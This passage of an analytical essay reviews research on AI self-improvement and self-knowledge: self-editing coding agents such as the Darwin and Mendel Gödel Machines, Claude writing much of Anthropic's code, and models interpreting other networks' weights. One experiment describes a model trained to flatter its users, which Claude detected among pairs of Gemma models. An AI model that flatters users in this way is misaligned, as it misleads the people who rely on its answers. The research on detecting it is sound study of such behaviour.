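The scaffolding developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench also worked with other models. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. If the edits had depended on special knowledge of the original model, that model should have benefited most, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more. This is not conclusive, because a stronger model may get more out of any good scaffolding.

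Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing, and the gains soon tapered off. So agents that had become better at coding also became better at improving agents. This does not show that an agent edits its own code better than another equally skilled agent would. Researchers could test that by giving two equally skilled agents the code and logs of one of them.

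A 2026 successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues), gives some indication of what kind of evidence these agents need. Earlier systems based each edit on an agent's record of one failed task. In this system, an agent can also compare its records of two different tasks to look for a recurring weakness, or compare its record of one task with another agent's record of the same task. The table gives results for a Qwen model on about 60 Polyglot tasks.

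| Evidence for each edit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original agent) | 50.8% |
| One of its own failures (an earlier system) | 77.9% |
| One failure, or two of its own records | 74.6% |
| One failure, or a comparison with another agent | 79.7% |
| All of these | 93.2% |

An agent benefited from comparing its own records only when it could also compare itself with others. The smaller differences are only a few tasks, and Liu and colleagues could not afford many repeated runs, so the order of the middle three rows may be due to chance. But the agents clearly did best with both kinds of comparison. A person, too, may not notice that she interrupts people until she watches a colleague who doesn't.

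*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the results of several such systems on parts of SWE-bench, from 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine to 78.3% for its Mendel successor. Much of this rise seems to have come from better weights, which none of these agents had read or changed, rather than from self-editing. Liu and colleagues' original agent, built on a newer model, already solved 68.3% of its tasks before it had edited anything.

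In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit more of their own code, including the procedure that turns an agent's logs into instructions for its next edit. In the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written that procedure and the agent could not change it. At predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the agents' score rose from 0 to 0.710, although the original agent had scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format.

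Some of these agents wrote code that stored memories and tracked how earlier versions had performed. These records are self-models in the sense used here, and the agents built them by observing the results of their own changes. The agents also became better at improving agents in general, since they made progress on grading maths solutions, a task they had not been developed for. But Zhang and colleagues kept the underlying models fixed, and do not claim to have shown that such improvement can speed itself up.

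### Code for the next model

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's own figures measure how much code Claude wrote, not how well it understood itself.

Claude is reading and writing source code here, some of which presumably helps to train later Claude models. This is closer to a seed AI than rewriting scaffolding is, because the training code shapes the weights. But Claude's changes to this code affect a successor's weights, not Claude's own, and Claude can't tell from the code what that successor will learn. The figure also isn't evidence that Claude has an advantage over an equally skilled model from another company with access to the same files.

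### Models that study other models' weights

AI systems have also begun to interpret weights, which is harder. Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did and how to repair them. They reported several successes. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the main experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and added controls.

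Claude recognised all 10 untrained networks as untrained. In 14 of 20 attempts, it named the Atari game that a network had learned to play. It also repaired a network that always failed to drive a simulated car up a mountain. Claude changed some of the weights in a single reply, and the network then succeeded in all 1,024 attempts. But the repaired network followed a textbook method, so Claude may have relied more on its knowledge of the task than on any insight into what had gone wrong.

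Claude did worse when asked what text a network had been trained on. Kundu trained three small language models, one on English, one on Python code and one on Japanese written in Roman letters. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5.5. One image network had ten outputs, four for vehicles and six for animals. From the weights, Claude correctly separated the two groups and recognised the training images as a well-known set. After Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but named the categories in their usual order, so every name was wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude's best guess for the training images was still the same set.

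Ahmed concludes that Claude does accurate arithmetic on parts of a network and fills in the meaning from memorized facts about familiar datasets. Most of these experiments were run only once, so the conclusion is tentative. Still, the pattern resembles the one Nisbett and Wilson describe in how people explain their choices.

A model may do better if it can also run the network. Kundu gave Claude the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often got stuck in loops, and let it test the model on batches of practice problems. With 50 batches, Claude's edits raised the model's score on a maths test from 6.7% to 58.1%. About a third of this gain came from an edit with the same effect as raising the temperature. Claude also changed how likely the model was to write "Wait" or to end its reasoning. Claude therefore improved the model mainly by adjusting its output, and may not have understood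 how the model did maths.

None of these experiments tested self-knowledge, because Claude was always studying another network. It could not have read its own weights in the same way. Kundu's most compact format needed about 2.6 tokens (pieces of text) per weight, so a million-token prompt would hold fewer than 400,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

A model could instead use a program to examine its weights a little at a time. Claude did this with pairs of Gemma models. It had access to about 100 million weights in each model, and in all six runs it identified the one trained to flatter users. But if Claude examined its own weights this way, another model could examine the same file. A model has an initial advantage in learning to explain activations in its own format, but closely related models share that format.

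### Experiments on an exact copy

Brains are hard to understand because they evolved without any documentation and nobody can measure everything that happens in a living one. The difficulty doesn't come from the brain being one's own, since scientists also struggle to understand the brains of rabbits. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a trained network is much easier to study, because researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment they like. They suggest that a future AI might understand networks that people never will.

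A digital system could use these advantages to study itself. It could save a copy, pause the copy partway through a calculation, record every activation, and change one number to see the effect. In principle, it could give two copies the same input and change only one thing between them. A woman who wonders whether her interviewer's friendliness made her take the job can't repeat the interview with someone colder. A model, however, could test whether a hint influenced its answer by having a copy answer the same question without the hint, repeating the test a thousand times if the answers vary by chance.

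Such experiments could answer some of the questions that people usually get wrong about their own mental processes. None of the stocking shoppers could repeat her choice with the stockings rearranged and no memory of the first time, but a model could run this test on a copy of itself and learn something about itself that it could not have reported beforehand.

Copies also make it safer for a system to change itself. An agent that edits its only copy might destroy the ability it needs to undo the mistake. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier versions that it can go back to. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that the agent always built on its latest working version, a bad edit made later improvements harder.

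However, these experiments do not give the system privileged access, because anyone with the same copy and equipment could run them. Its developers are usually better placed to do so, since they hold the weights and decide what the model can open. A model in an ordinary conversation has no copy of itself to experiment on unless the developers provide one.
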